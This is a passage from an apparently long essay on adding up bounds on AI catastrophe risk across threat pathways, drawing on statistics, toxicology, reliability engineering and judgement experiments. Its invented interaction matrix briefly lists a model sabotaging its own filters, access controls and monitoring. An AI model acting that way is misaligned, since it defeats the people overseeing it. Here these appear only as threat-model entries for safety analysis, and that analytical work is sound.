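In the third case, neither event is a catastrophe by itself. Suppose in 5% of years somebody uses the model to cause a disease outbreak that kills 400 people, and in 4% of years somebody uses it for a cyberattack that closes hospitals and kills 100. If the hospitals close during the outbreak, patients go untreated and 1,500 people die.

The separate probabilities allow the chance of both happening in the same year to be anywhere from 0, if the two never coincide, to 4%, if every year with the cyberattack also has the outbreak. If they are independent, it is 0.2%. If criminals see an outbreak as a good moment to extort hospitals, and attack in one outbreak year out of five, it is 1%, as much as the sum of the four bounds (own arithmetic). The two would also have to coincide in the same weeks, which lowers these figures by an amount that depends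 on how long each lasts.

No per-threat bound covers this catastrophe. The biological team's 0.4% is for outbreaks that reach 1,000 deaths with the hospitals open, and the cyber team's 0.3% is for attacks that kill 1,000 people with no epidemic under way. The scenario could be counted as biological misuse, since someone used the model to release a pathogen and a catastrophe followed. The list would then have no gap, but the 0.4% would be wrong because it assumes the hospitals are open. Either way, the total omits the same risk. The example's definition of catastrophe also requires a "single event", and a developer who hasn't decided whether an outbreak and a cyberattack together make up one can't tell whether the case counts at all.

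Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general pattern, in which disturbances that people could manage separately do more damage when they coincide, reinforce each other and weaken the response. They note that they have not shown this to be more likely than a single large disaster. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which small failures in complex, tightly connected systems interact in ways nobody foresaw. Yet Chin's profile of biological and chemical weapons risk treats it as linear and caused by a single agent. That is a reasonable description of the threat by itself, and most biological risk teams work this way, but it does not account for the hospitals.

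### Competing risks

Teams that study one threat often estimate how likely its pathway would be if nothing else happened first. The actual chance is different because an earlier catastrophe can prevent a later one, for instance if it leads the developer to shut the model down. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, as in mortality studies, where a person who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer.

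In an invented example, with probabilities made large so the effect is easy to see, one pathway alone would cause a catastrophe in 20% of years and a second, independent pathway alone would do so in 10%. Once one catastrophe happens, the other can't happen that year. Otherwise, both would happen in 2% of years. Each pathway is equally likely to come first in those years, so each loses one percentage point. Their actual chances are 19% and 9%, which add up to exactly 28%, the chance of any catastrophe. The standalone probabilities add up to 30% (own arithmetic).

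Here the error is on the safe side, and with probabilities as low as those in the main example it is negligible, a few thousandths of a percentage point in the sum. But the estimate will be too low if the team takes "nothing else happened" to exclude every *disturbance* from other threats, rather than only the catastrophes that would end the exposure. The team then leaves out the years with weakened access controls and gets 0.1%, when the actual chance is 0.295%.

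### Remedies and what each one costs

The most direct remedy is to ask each team for the marginal probability of its pathway, meaning the probability whatever happens on the others. Mathematically, this completely fixes the first two compound cases. The drawback, as with expected deaths, is that each team has to learn about the other teams' threats. The biological team must know how often thieves take the weights, and the security team must know how often the model writes bad security code. A team can avoid this by assuming the worst, for example that attackers have a copy of the model without any filters. The resulting bound holds in every case, but it gives the developer no credit for its filters. For a capable model, it may be too high to be useful.

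Marginal probabilities also fix the third case if the biological team counts every outbreak that ends in 1,000 deaths, including those that would not have reached that toll without a hospital shutdown. But someone has to think of that combination before the team can count it.

**An interaction matrix.** A table with the pathways along both sides prompts people to think of combinations. Each cell records how an event of the kind in the row, even one far below the threshold for a catastrophe, could make the threat in the column more likely or more deadly. For the invented example it might look like this:

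| If this happens … | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Sabotage by the model | Theft of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | – | Criminals extort hospitals during an outbreak | Fewer staff at work to check the model's output | Fewer security staff at work |
| Cyberattack | Closed hospitals raise the death toll | – | Monitoring goes offline | Access controls go offline |
| Sabotage by the model | The model weakens its own filters | The model plants flaws in software that others use | – | The model weakens access controls |
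| Theft of the model | Attackers have a copy without filters | Attackers have a copy without filters | A copy runs without monitoring | – |

A table of each pathway's effect on every other has 12 cells for four pathways and 90 for ten, because the effect of theft on biological misuse is separate from the effect of biological misuse on theft. Counting each pair once, as Jackson and colleagues do for the parameters of a risk model, gives 10 pairs for five items and 45 for ten.

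The cells are easier to fill with words than with probabilities. Suppose each of the four threats has a smaller event with a 5% annual probability, and any two of these events would be catastrophic together. If they are all independent, each pair has a probability of 0.25%, and the six pairs add up to 1.5%, more than the original sum (own arithmetic). Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependence can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. The matrix also covers only pairs of threats. A scenario in which the model weakens the access controls, thieves take the weights and a third group uses them to make a weapon crosses three threat models, so the reader has to combine two cells to see it.

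Instead of four separate analyses, the developer could draw a single scenario tree that starts with the possible initiating events and branches on whether each safeguard works, for example whether the access controls hold, the thieves are caught and the hospitals are open. The probability of each final branch is the product of the conditional probabilities along its path. The final branches are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add exactly. A shared assumption appears once, as a branching point, instead of being built into four separate bounds.

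The tree requires many conditional probabilities. A Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it influences, is more compact. Even there, an event with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations (own arithmetic). Jackson and colleagues add that standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. A tree also needs redrawing whenever the AI model, its safeguards or its users change. Most of the experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected the field to need several risk models for different questions. They thought this was a good thing, because disagreement between models shows which assumptions matter.

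A developer with four pathways should probably fill in the matrix first and then build a tree only for the cells that look dangerous. The rest can stay in the sum, as long as the entries are marginal probabilities.

None of these methods covers a route that nobody has thought of, so the integrated tree needs a branch for "other" just as the list does. Adding a residual term of 0.2% for such routes raises the ceiling in the invented example from 1.0% to 1.2%, but anyone who adds it has to defend the 0.2%.

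### Is the residual term only a guess?

An obvious objection is that nobody can have evidence for the probability of a scenario nobody has thought of, so adding an invented number to four carefully argued ones makes the total look more scientific than it is. Barrett and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in cybersecurity. The safety case they examined relied on a promise to monitor for novel AI-enabled attacks after release, so any doubt about that monitoring called for a risk assessment of attacks that nobody could yet describe.

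But leaving the term out is also a guess, because it sets the probability to zero, which nobody believes. In a similar sum, Sienicki and Sienicki split the chance of an existential outcome, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, into the part that follows a large catastrophe and the part that arrives without one, for instance through gradual dependence on AI. They note that omitting the second part requires assuming that it is zero.

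Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, complained that a list of accidents is never complete and that they were worried about the ones the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category to the list and using evidence, rather than a guess, to estimate its probability. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that no such accident has happened yet, since it would otherwise be on the list. Applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, to the years without such an accident gives a lower estimate.

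For AI this evidence is weak. Suppose a reviewer thinks the residual risk is either 1% or 0.1% a year, with equal probability. After five years without an unlisted catastrophe, the probability of the higher figure falls from 50% to 49%. It would take about 325 such years to reduce it to 5% (own arithmetic). The nuclear industry can pool the records of many similar plants, as Kaplan and Garrick suggest. AI developers can pool their records too, but models change so quickly that a year without a catastrophe from one model is poor evidence about the next.

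The argument has a second problem, which Kaplan and Garrick state without drawing the consequence. If analysts add every surprise to the list as soon as it happens, the "other" category will always have a recorded count of zero, however often they are surprised. A fairer test is to take the list from some years ago and count how many later accidents were missing from it.

Ord and colleagues face the same complaint about estimating the chance that an argument is flawed. They concede that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, but argue that crude estimates are enough to change how one reads a small number. They add that although ignorance might as easily lower a risk as raise it in general, a stated probability close to zero can hardly go lower. They accept that no argument removes the doubt entirely, but a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces it. For the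 residual term, that could mean having a separate group draw up its own list of pathways without seeing the first.

A harder objection is that a developer who is free to choose the size of the buffer will choose a convenient one. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an "ample buffer" for unknown risks, but "ample" is undefined, and a company close to its ceiling has every reason to call a small buffer ample. One response is to calculate the buffer that the ceiling implies. If the developer has committed to a ceiling of 1.2% and the four bounds add up to 1.0%, then claiming that the system meets the ceiling also means claiming that everything missing from the list adds at most 0.2%. Reviewers can dispute that claim directly by naming scenarios that the list leaves out and asking whether their combined probability could exceed 0.2%.

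## Combining upper confidence bounds: theory and numerical tests

A reviewer who accepts the list of pathways and the buffer for omitted ones can still doubt the four numbers. Teams compute them from test results, which can be good by luck. A 95% upper bound allows for that luck on one pathway, but confidence in the sum of four such bounds may be much lower or much higher than 95%, depending on how the four teams could be wrong.

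### What a 95% upper bound promises

An upper confidence bound is a limit that a team computes from data with a method that gives a limit above the true value in a stated share of cases. If 1,000 teams each ran their own tests and used a 95% method, about 950 would publish a limit above the true value and about 50 a limit below it, and no team would know which group it was in. The 95% describes how often the method works, and any single published bound is either high enough or not.

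For tests that end in pass or fail, many statisticians use the Clopper–Pearson limit. *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping* (2006) adopts it but notes the common complaint that it is too cautious. The limit holds at least as often as its stated confidence level, and sometimes more often.

Suppose the four bounds in the invented example (0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%) are all 95% bounds, so each has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The union bound also applies to these errors, so the chance that at least one bound is too low is at most 20%. The joint confidence, that all four bounds hold at once, is therefore at least 80%. Without further information, 80% is also the most confidence anyone can guarantee for their sum, 1.0%, as a bound on the total.

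The actual joint confidence depends on how the teams' mistakes are related. It is 80% if no two teams are ever wrong together, 81.5% if their mistakes are independent, and 95% if all four are always wrong together. The guaranteed joint confidence falls as more bounds are combined, to 50% for ten bounds at 95% and zero for twenty (own arithmetic).

The sum can be high enough even when one of the bounds is too low. If the true risk of biological misuse is 0.45%, above its bound of 0.4%, but the other three bounds are each 0.1 points too high, the summed bound of 1.0% still holds. How often this happens depends on how far the correct bounds are above the true risks. If a method reports the exact risk in 95% of cases and zero in the rest, its correct bounds have no excess to offset an error, so a single mistake makes the sum too low.

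This can happen outside invented cases. American regulators have long estimated the cancer risk of a chemical mixture by adding up the upper bounds for its separate chemicals. Kodell, Ahn and colleagues (1995), in *Upper bound risk estimates for mixtures of carcinogens*, set out to measure how much this practice overstates the risk, using simulated data for which they knew the true risk. Unexpectedly, they found that when a chemical's risk rose almost in proportion to the dose, the sum of the upper bounds could cover the true risk less often than its stated confidence level.

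### Asking more of each bound

A developer who wants 95% joint confidence can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the four bounds. If each team uses a 98.75% method, each bound has at most a 1.25% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most four times 1.25%, or 5%. Since this relies only on the union bound, it works however the teams' mistakes are related.

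The correction increases the safety margin only moderately. When errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), a 95% upper bound lies 1.64 standard deviations above the best estimate. With four pathways, each bound needs 98.75% confidence and lies 2.24 standard deviations above the best estimate, which makes the margin 36% larger. With ten pathways, each bound needs 99.5% confidence, and the margin is 57% larger than at 95% (own arithmetic).

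The shares need not be equal. If biological tests are expensive and the others are cheap, the developer can give the biological bound 3.5% of the permitted error and each of the others 0.5%. The biological team then needs fewer tests to reach the same bound, while the other teams need more. The developer must choose the shares before seeing the results. Otherwise it could give the largest share to whichever bound came out worst, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

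### Clean test results on every pathway

Catastrophes are rare, so the tests used to support a low bound will often contain no failures. Suppose the developer could simulate one year of a threat, with attackers, safeguards and luck varying as they would in reality, and see whether a catastrophe followed. It simulates 2,995 independent years for each pathway, and none ends in a catastrophe.

If the probability of a catastrophe is p per year, the chance of 2,995 years without one is (1 − p)^2995. This chance is 5% at p = 0.10% and smaller at any higher p. A developer who announces "at most 0.10%" after such a record will therefore be wrong no more than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n clean trials is 3/n.

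No real test replays a whole year, so a more realistic trial is one attempted attack, which gives a bound per attempt. If the developer expects up to ten serious attempts a year, 2,995 clean attempts give an annual bound of 1.0%, instead of the 0.10% they would give if each trial covered a whole year (own arithmetic).

In the imaginary simulation, adding the four 95% bounds gives 0.40%, with a guaranteed joint confidence of 80%. With the Bonferroni correction, each bound rises to 0.146% and the sum to 0.58%, at 95% confidence. But a developer who claims 0.40% only when every test series is clean will be wrong at most 5% of the time, even without the correction. If the four probabilities add up to more than 0.40%, at least one of them must be above 0.10%, and that pathway had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. The chance that all four records are clean is therefore also below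 5%. Adding the bounds guarantees only 80% in general because the guarantee must also cover cases in which the tests find failures.

If the four test series are independent, the developer can claim an upper bound much lower than 0.40%. Engineers had already solved this problem for series systems, which fail whenever at least one component fails. Four pathways to catastrophe have the same structure. Buehler's 1957 method ranks every possible set of test results from best to worst. The bound on the total is the highest total at which results at least as good as the observed ones would have a 5% chance of occurring.

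Four clean records are the best possible result, so only one probability matters. With independent series, the chance that all four are clean is Q^2995, where

Q = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)

When the pathway probabilities are small, Q is almost exactly 1 minus their sum. Setting Q^2995 equal to 5% therefore gives an upper bound of 0.10% on the total, the same as for a single pathway, however the risk is divided among the four.

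Four threats combined can have the same upper bound as one. Each separate bound allows for the chance that its own tests were lucky, so adding the bounds allows for all four series being that lucky at once. If each pathway really had a probability of 0.10%, four clean records would turn up about once in 160,000 attempts (own arithmetic).

| Four clean series of 2,995 trials (own arithmetic) | Ceiling on the total | Guaranteed confidence | Must the four series be independent of each other? |
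|---|---|---|---|
| Add four 95% bounds, general recipe | 0.40% | 80% | No |
| Add four 98.75% bounds | 0.58% | 95% | No |
| Add four 95% bounds, claiming a total only if all series are clean | 0.40% | 95% | No |
| Calculate the total directly | 0.10% | 95% | Yes |

When the series differ in length, the shortest one determines the ceiling. With 300 clean trials for biological misuse and a million for each of the others, the direct calculation gives 0.99%, because all the remaining risk might lie in the pathway with the fewest tests. A developer with a fixed number of trials therefore gets the lowest ceiling by splitting them equally. If the tests find failures, the Lindstrom–Madden method converts the separate series into one equivalent series. One failure in one of the four series raises the ceiling to about 0.16%, compared with 0.46% from adding the separate bounds (own arithmetic).

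*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) applies the same idea to software. It derives a bound from failure-free tests of a system's components, for cases where the standard approach of testing the whole system as a black box is infeasible. A follow-up paper, *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022), finds the best way to divide a limited number of tests among the components of a system with any structure. For AI, black-box testing would mean replaying years in which all four threats are present. Replaying 2,995 such years without a catastrophe would limit the total to 0.10% directly, and would cover the compound scenarios that separate tests miss.

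The 0.10% bound assumes that the simulated years resemble real ones, since trials with weak attackers do not bound the risk from stronger ones. It also assumes that the trials within a series are independent. If the 2,995 trials are about 300 different attacks with ten small variations each, and the variations always succeed or fail together, the bound is about 1%, ten times as high (own arithmetic). A developer who patches the model after a failure and restarts the count on the same attacks also breaks the independence assumption, because the developer has fitted the model to the test.

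Independence between trials is hard to prove, but Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assessors don't have to assume it. Their method includes the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation and still gives a conservative bound from failure-free tests. The discount also requires the four series to be independent of each other, so an error that affects all of them removes it.

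### Errors that partly cancel

Many risk estimates consist of a best estimate and an upper bound, and the best estimate may be too high or too low. If the four teams' errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel in the sum. Gaylor and Chen (1996), in *A Simple Upper Limit for the Sum of the Risks*, similarly argue that adding upper bounds on cancer risk is too conservative because the risks from all the chemicals are unlikely to be at their maximum together.

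They propose another formula, which Gaylor and Chen (1997), in *Strategy for Cost-Effective Reduction of the Sum of Health Risk Estimates*, write out. With P for a best estimate and L for its upper bound:

bound on the total = sum of all P + √(sum of all (L − P)²)

The best estimates add, while the margins between them and their upper bounds combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose that each of four pathways has a best estimate of 0.05% and an upper bound of 0.25%. The best estimates add up to 0.2%. Each margin is 0.2 percentage points, so the combined margin is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4 points. The combined upper bound is 0.6%, compared with 1.0% from adding the four bounds (own arithmetic). If the same mistake affects all four estimates, the errors no longer cancel and the combined upper bound goes back to 1.0%.

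Gaylor and Chen also give a shortcut for best estimates close to zero: take the square root of the sum of the squared upper bounds. For the four bounds in the main invented example, this gives 0.55%, a little over half of the 1.0%. But the shortcut is safe only when the best estimates are negligible. For the pathways with a best estimate of 0.05%, it gives 0.5%, below the 0.6% from the full formula (own arithmetic).

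According to two earlier papers that Gaylor and Chen cite, the formula gives an exact confidence limit if the estimates are normally distributed. Normality is a poor assumption for rare catastrophes. A normal distribution centred on 0.05%, with 5% of its values above 0.25%, has about a third of its values below zero, and a probability cannot be negative. If each team's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and never goes below zero, the 95% limit on the total is about 0.7% (own arithmetic, using a standard approximation).

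The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) warns that adding the components' upper bounds, all set at the same confidence level, does not generally produce a meaningful confidence bound on the total. The sum of enough independent components is roughly normal, but that is little help with only a few. The report's usual answer is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one possible value for each risk, adds them, repeats this many thousands of times and finds the value that only 5% of the totals exceed. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the analyst's input distributions.

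The formula squares the margins, so the largest one has the most effect on the total. In the main example, removing the theft risk entirely would lower the shortcut's total from 0.55% to 0.54% and the plain sum from 1.0% to 0.9% (own arithmetic). A developer deciding which team should run more tests would therefore reach different conclusions with the two methods.

Gaylor and Chen's 1997 paper also considers how to divide a budget to lower the total risk. In its example, three risks of 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000 cost $1 million, $9 million and $3 million to halve. The best plan for a $10 million budget spends $6.8 million on the third risk, $2.3 million on the first and $0.9 million on the second, which lowers the total from 6 to 2.7 in 10,000. An equal split would lower it to 3.0 (own arithmetic). Gaylor and Chen conclude that reducing every risk to the same level is generally not the best strategy.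 The same reasoning applies to a developer who sets the same risk ceiling for every AI threat.

### Improbable sums and misleading sums

Cogliano (1997), in *Plausible Upper Bounds*, examines how much the plain sum of upper bounds overstates the risk in practice. He calls a sum *improbable* if there is only a remote chance that the true total is that high, and *misleading* if the true total is likely to be very different. In four case studies of cancer risk, the sums became increasingly improbable as the number of risks grew, but they did not become misleading.

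The pathways with a best estimate of 0.05% and an upper bound of 0.25% show how both can be true. For this calculation, assume independent normal errors:

| Number of pathways (own arithmetic) | Sum of the 95% bounds | Chance that the total is higher | 95% bound on the total | Sum divided by that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 1 in 20 | 0.25% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.6% | 1.7 |
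| 10 | 2.5% | 1 in 10 million | 1.13% | 2.2 |

With ten pathways, a total as high as 2.5% is hardly credible, but it is only about twice the proper limit. That is a modest error in risk assessment, where estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew on this work in its 2000 guidance on chemical mixtures, which concluded that adding upper bounds is not overly conservative for most mixtures of a few components. In a two-chemical calculation cited there, the plain sum was 4.9 in 10 million and a more exact 95% bound was 4.3 in 10 million. The largest errors came when all the chemicals contributed about equally. The guidance also reports Cogliano's suggestion that assessors adjust the sum downward, for example by dividing it by 2, to get a more plausible upper bound or even a central estimate.

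The studies give a developer little reason to halve its own 1.0% in the same way. Cogliano notes that the overall risk depends on the number of estimates, the shape of each distribution, and whether the risks are independent and additive. Cancer assessors have laboratory data on these matters for many chemicals, but nobody has comparable data for AI pathways.

Even for chemicals, the risks do not always add. The EPA guidance describes a study of lung cancer among asbestos workers who smoked. The study found about 602 deaths per 100,000 person-years, compared with about 170 expected if smoking and asbestos had acted independently. A more precise bound on each risk would not have revealed this difference, because the error was in assuming that the two risks add.

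### Multiplying cautious factors

Most of the caution in a safety argument may come from the bounds on individual pathways. A team usually estimates a pathway's probability by multiplying several factors, such as the chance that someone attempts an attack, that the model gives useful help and that the attack then succeeds. If the team uses an upper bound for every factor, the product can be far too high.

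*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) analyses this effect. If a risk is the product of independent factors, multiplying their 95th percentiles (the value each has only a 5% chance of exceeding) gives a higher percentile of the risk than the 95th, sometimes much higher. Take five independent lognormal factors, each with a 95th percentile five times its median. Multiplying the five upper values gives 3,125 times the median risk, while the true 95th percentile of the product is about 37 times the median, so the cautious figure is about 85 times too high (own arithmetic). By comparison, adding ten bounds in the previous table overstated the limit by a factor of 2.2. The EPA guidance notes the same contrast, citing Cogliano's milder results for sums and one study that found substantial excess caution in products.

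Modest caution about each factor in a risk estimate compounds when the factors are multiplied. In *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 critique of American regulators, Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors use twice the expected value of each, their estimate is 32 times too high. They also describe a study of a dry-cleaning fluid in which using just two possible values for each of three factors produced estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

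Their main worry is that different assessors exaggerate by different amounts, which distorts priorities. The same could happen with AI. If the biological team chooses a cautious value at every step and the sabotage team uses best estimates, biological misuse will dominate the sum whether or not it is the greater danger. The 0.4% and the 0.2% would both be labelled "upper bound", and a reader could not tell how much caution each contains. The developer can avoid this by having each team report a best estimate beside its bound.

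### When every percentile is near zero

Adding cautious upper bounds can also make the total too low. This can happen when a bound expresses a person's judgement rather than the results of repeated trials, so that a 95% bound is the 95th percentile of that person's uncertainty about the risk.

Suppose each of four pathways independently has a 4% chance of being a serious risk, for example because tests missed a dangerous ability. A serious pathway has a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe each year, and the others have a negligible probability. Each pathway has a 96% chance of being negligible, so its 95th percentile is close to zero, and so is the sum of the four percentiles. But the chance that at least one pathway is serious is 15%, so the 95th percentile of the total risk is 10% a year.

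| Measure (invented example, own arithmetic) | One pathway | Four pathways added | The same measure for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | about 0% | about 0% | 10% |
| 98.75th percentile | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Mean | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The mistake is to treat the sum of the four near-zero bounds as a 95% bound. Each bound is 96% likely to hold, but all four hold together with a probability of 85%, which is above the minimum the union bound guarantees. The Bonferroni correction gives a valid ceiling, but that ceiling is 40% rather than almost zero, because each 98.75% bound must cover an outcome with a 4% probability.

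Banks know this problem from value at risk, a standard financial measure of the loss that a portfolio has only a stated small chance of exceeding. If two independent loans each have a 4% chance of default, the value at risk of each is zero at the 95% level. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one default, so the value at risk of the pair is the loss on a whole loan (own arithmetic). Spreading money over several loans usually reduces risk, but it can increase value at risk.

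In 1981, G. D. Makarov worked out how high a percentile of a sum can go when the separate distributions are known but their dependence is not, a question that Ferson and colleagues trace to the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. For two quantities, the lowest guaranteed upper bound comes from the best unequal split of the permitted error. So for two pathways, a developer who knows nothing about dependence can't improve on a Bonferroni correction with a well-chosen split.

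Means avoid the problem because, like expected harms, they can be added however the quantities depend on each other. The mean is also the right number to use as a single probability of catastrophe for next year, because it weights each possible level of risk by its probability.

But a developer can't work out a mean from a 95% bound alone, because the bound doesn't limit the risk in the other 5% of cases. If a team is 95% sure that a risk is at most 0.10%, and knows nothing else, the mean could be as high as 5.1%, because a catastrophe might be certain in the remaining 5%. The means of four such pathways could add up to 20%. If the team can also show that the risk is never above 1%, the mean is at most 0.145%, and four pathways add up to at most 0.58% (own arithmetic). To get a useful mean, a developer therefore needs evidence about how high the risk could be if the bound fails.

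### Stated bounds are often too narrow

Every method so far assumes that the stated confidence of the separate bounds is accurate. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, tested how reliable such statements are by comparing old scientific measurements with newer, much more precise ones. In 1961, for instance, physicists gave the mass of the electron as 0.510976 MeV/c², with a standard error of 0.000007. The 1990 value was 3.3 of those standard errors away.

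He collected 79 pairs of old and new measurements of elementary particles, 185 of the magnetic properties of atomic nuclei and 76 of how nuclei scatter neutrons. If the stated errors had been right and followed the normal distribution, about 5% of the old values would have been more than two standard errors from the new ones. The actual share was between 15% and 30%. About 5% were more than four standard errors away, roughly 700 times as many as the normal distribution predicts. These shares may understate the problem, because he had excluded old values that were more than ten standard errors off.

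Outside physics, lawyers had asked for repeat measurements of uranium in the soil around a former weapons plant at Fernald, Ohio, and about 200 pairs of results gave a similar distribution of errors. Forecasts did worse. Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections from 1973 with the actual figures for 1985, and American energy projections from the 1980s with the actual figures for 1990. He found many more large errors than the forecasters' stated ranges allowed for. The energy projections were no more reliable for whole sectors of the economy than for individual ones, although he had expected them to be, since adding should let errors cancel.

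He proposes multiplying the stated uncertainty by a safety factor based on how wrong similar past estimates have been. For errors like those in the physics data, a 95% range should extend 3.8 standard deviations on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. For errors like those in the forecasts, his approximate formula gives about 8 standard deviations (own arithmetic).

The first correction roughly doubles the margins. In the example with best estimates of 0.05% and upper bounds of 0.25%, doubling the margins raises each upper bound to 0.45%. Gaylor and Chen's formula then gives a total of 1.0% instead of 0.6%, which equals the plain sum of the original bounds. The plain sum of the new bounds is 1.8% (own arithmetic). Allowing for the overconfidence found in a good physics laboratory therefore cancels the saving from independent errors here.

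The Bonferroni correction is also vulnerable to understated errors. To give a long list of pathways 95% joint confidence, a developer needs very high confidence in each bound. That confidence depends on the far tail of the error distribution, where Shlyakhter found the stated errors least reliable. With 50 pathways, each bound needs 99.9% confidence, or 3.1 standard deviations if errors are normal (own arithmetic). In his physics data, errors of that size were far more common than one in a thousand.

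In Shlyakhter's example of children's cancer risk from benzene in soil, the excess caution from multiplying upper bounds made up for this overconfidence. Multiplying the upper values of the factors gave about the same risk as a simulation that allowed for errors as large as those in the physics data. He calls the match coincidental and warns that in other cases the product of upper limits may not be conservative enough.

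He also concedes that a default safety factor ignores a study's details, and that analysts usually have records that are only partly relevant. This limitation is serious for AI because nobody can compare past estimates of catastrophe risk with precise later values, as Shlyakhter did for the electron. Estimates of AI risk depend on what attackers and future models will do, so they resemble population and energy forecasts more than particle measurements. This is a reason to choose the larger factor.

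## Experiments on missed scenarios, split categories and shared errors

Researchers can test the kinds of judgement used in catastrophe estimates on easier subjects, such as broken-down cars, causes of death and small computer programs. Some of the errors they have found make a sum of risks too high, and others make it too low.

### What people leave out of "other"

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh category for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each category caused. Some saw a version with three branches missing. The researchers warned every group that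 the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

A student who noticed the gap should have moved the share of the missing branches into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, including those of a repeat with professional mechanics:

| Group | People | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would make up for the gap |
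|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | – |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, other engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The two groups of students moved 16% and 28% of the missing share into "all other problems", and the mechanics moved 41% (own arithmetic). The rest went to the remaining branches. For example, the students' figure for the battery rose from 26% to 43% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet Slovic and colleagues judge them almost as insensitive as the students. With 13 and 16 people in the two groups, it is hard to tell how much better the mechanics did.

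The answers had to add up to 100, so any share that did not go to "other" had to go to a listed branch. A risk estimate has no such constraint, so it can leave out the missing share. A second study about the car found the same result and also asked how likely the car was to fail to start for any reason. People who saw a shortened tree gave a lower answer than people who saw the full one.

The experiment is relevant to the residual term. Suppose reviewers of the invented example look at the four pathways and assign 0.2% to everything else. If they recover only 41% of what is missing, as the mechanics did, the residual should be about 0.5%. If they recover 16%, it should be 1.25%, more than the four bounds combined (own arithmetic). The 41% and 16% come from a familiar breakdown and may not carry over to a rare disaster, so they illustrate how large the error could be but can't serve as correction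 factors. The benchmark is also only the judgement of other people who saw the full tree, which may have had gaps of its own.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether trust in the diagram could explain the students' underestimate, since a reader might sensibly conclude that any cause researchers left off must be rare. They varied how credible the cover story was and could trace none of the underestimate to credibility. They found two other reasons for it. People estimate from the causes that come to mind, and a tree brings to mind the causes it shows. People are also unsure where a cause belongs. With the ignition branch gone, someone who thinks of a worn spark plug might count it under "other engine problems" instead of "all other problems".

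Both mechanisms could affect a list of AI threats. A reviewer who has just read four pathways will probably think of variations on them, which is a reason to collect reviewers' own scenarios before showing them the developer's list. Because the categories were unclear, each team could assume that the other had counted the biological attack with stolen weights.

How easily a scenario comes to mind also affects the probability people give it once it is on the list. When students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes, they put homicide at nearly four times the number for diabetes, although diabetes killed about twice as many people. Slovic and colleagues report that the estimates had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in two newspapers, though they add that newspapers may also follow what the public cares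 about. If the people who set the bounds for an AI system have the same bias, they will give an engineered plague a higher bound than a less vivid failure that is equally likely.

### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Omitted branches make a sum too low, but splitting a threat into parts tends to make it too high when the numbers come from people's judgement. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but the longer description reminds people of more ways it could happen, so they judge it more likely.

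In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. The average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The average estimate for unnatural causes as a whole was 32%, while the averages for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

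Tversky and Koehler call this pattern subadditivity: people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. It does not appear with only an event and its opposite, for which people's estimates add up to 100%. It is weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities. An assessor who asks "in how many of 1,000 such years?" should therefore get more consistent estimates, though the students in the car experiment also answered in frequencies and still did not notice the gaps.

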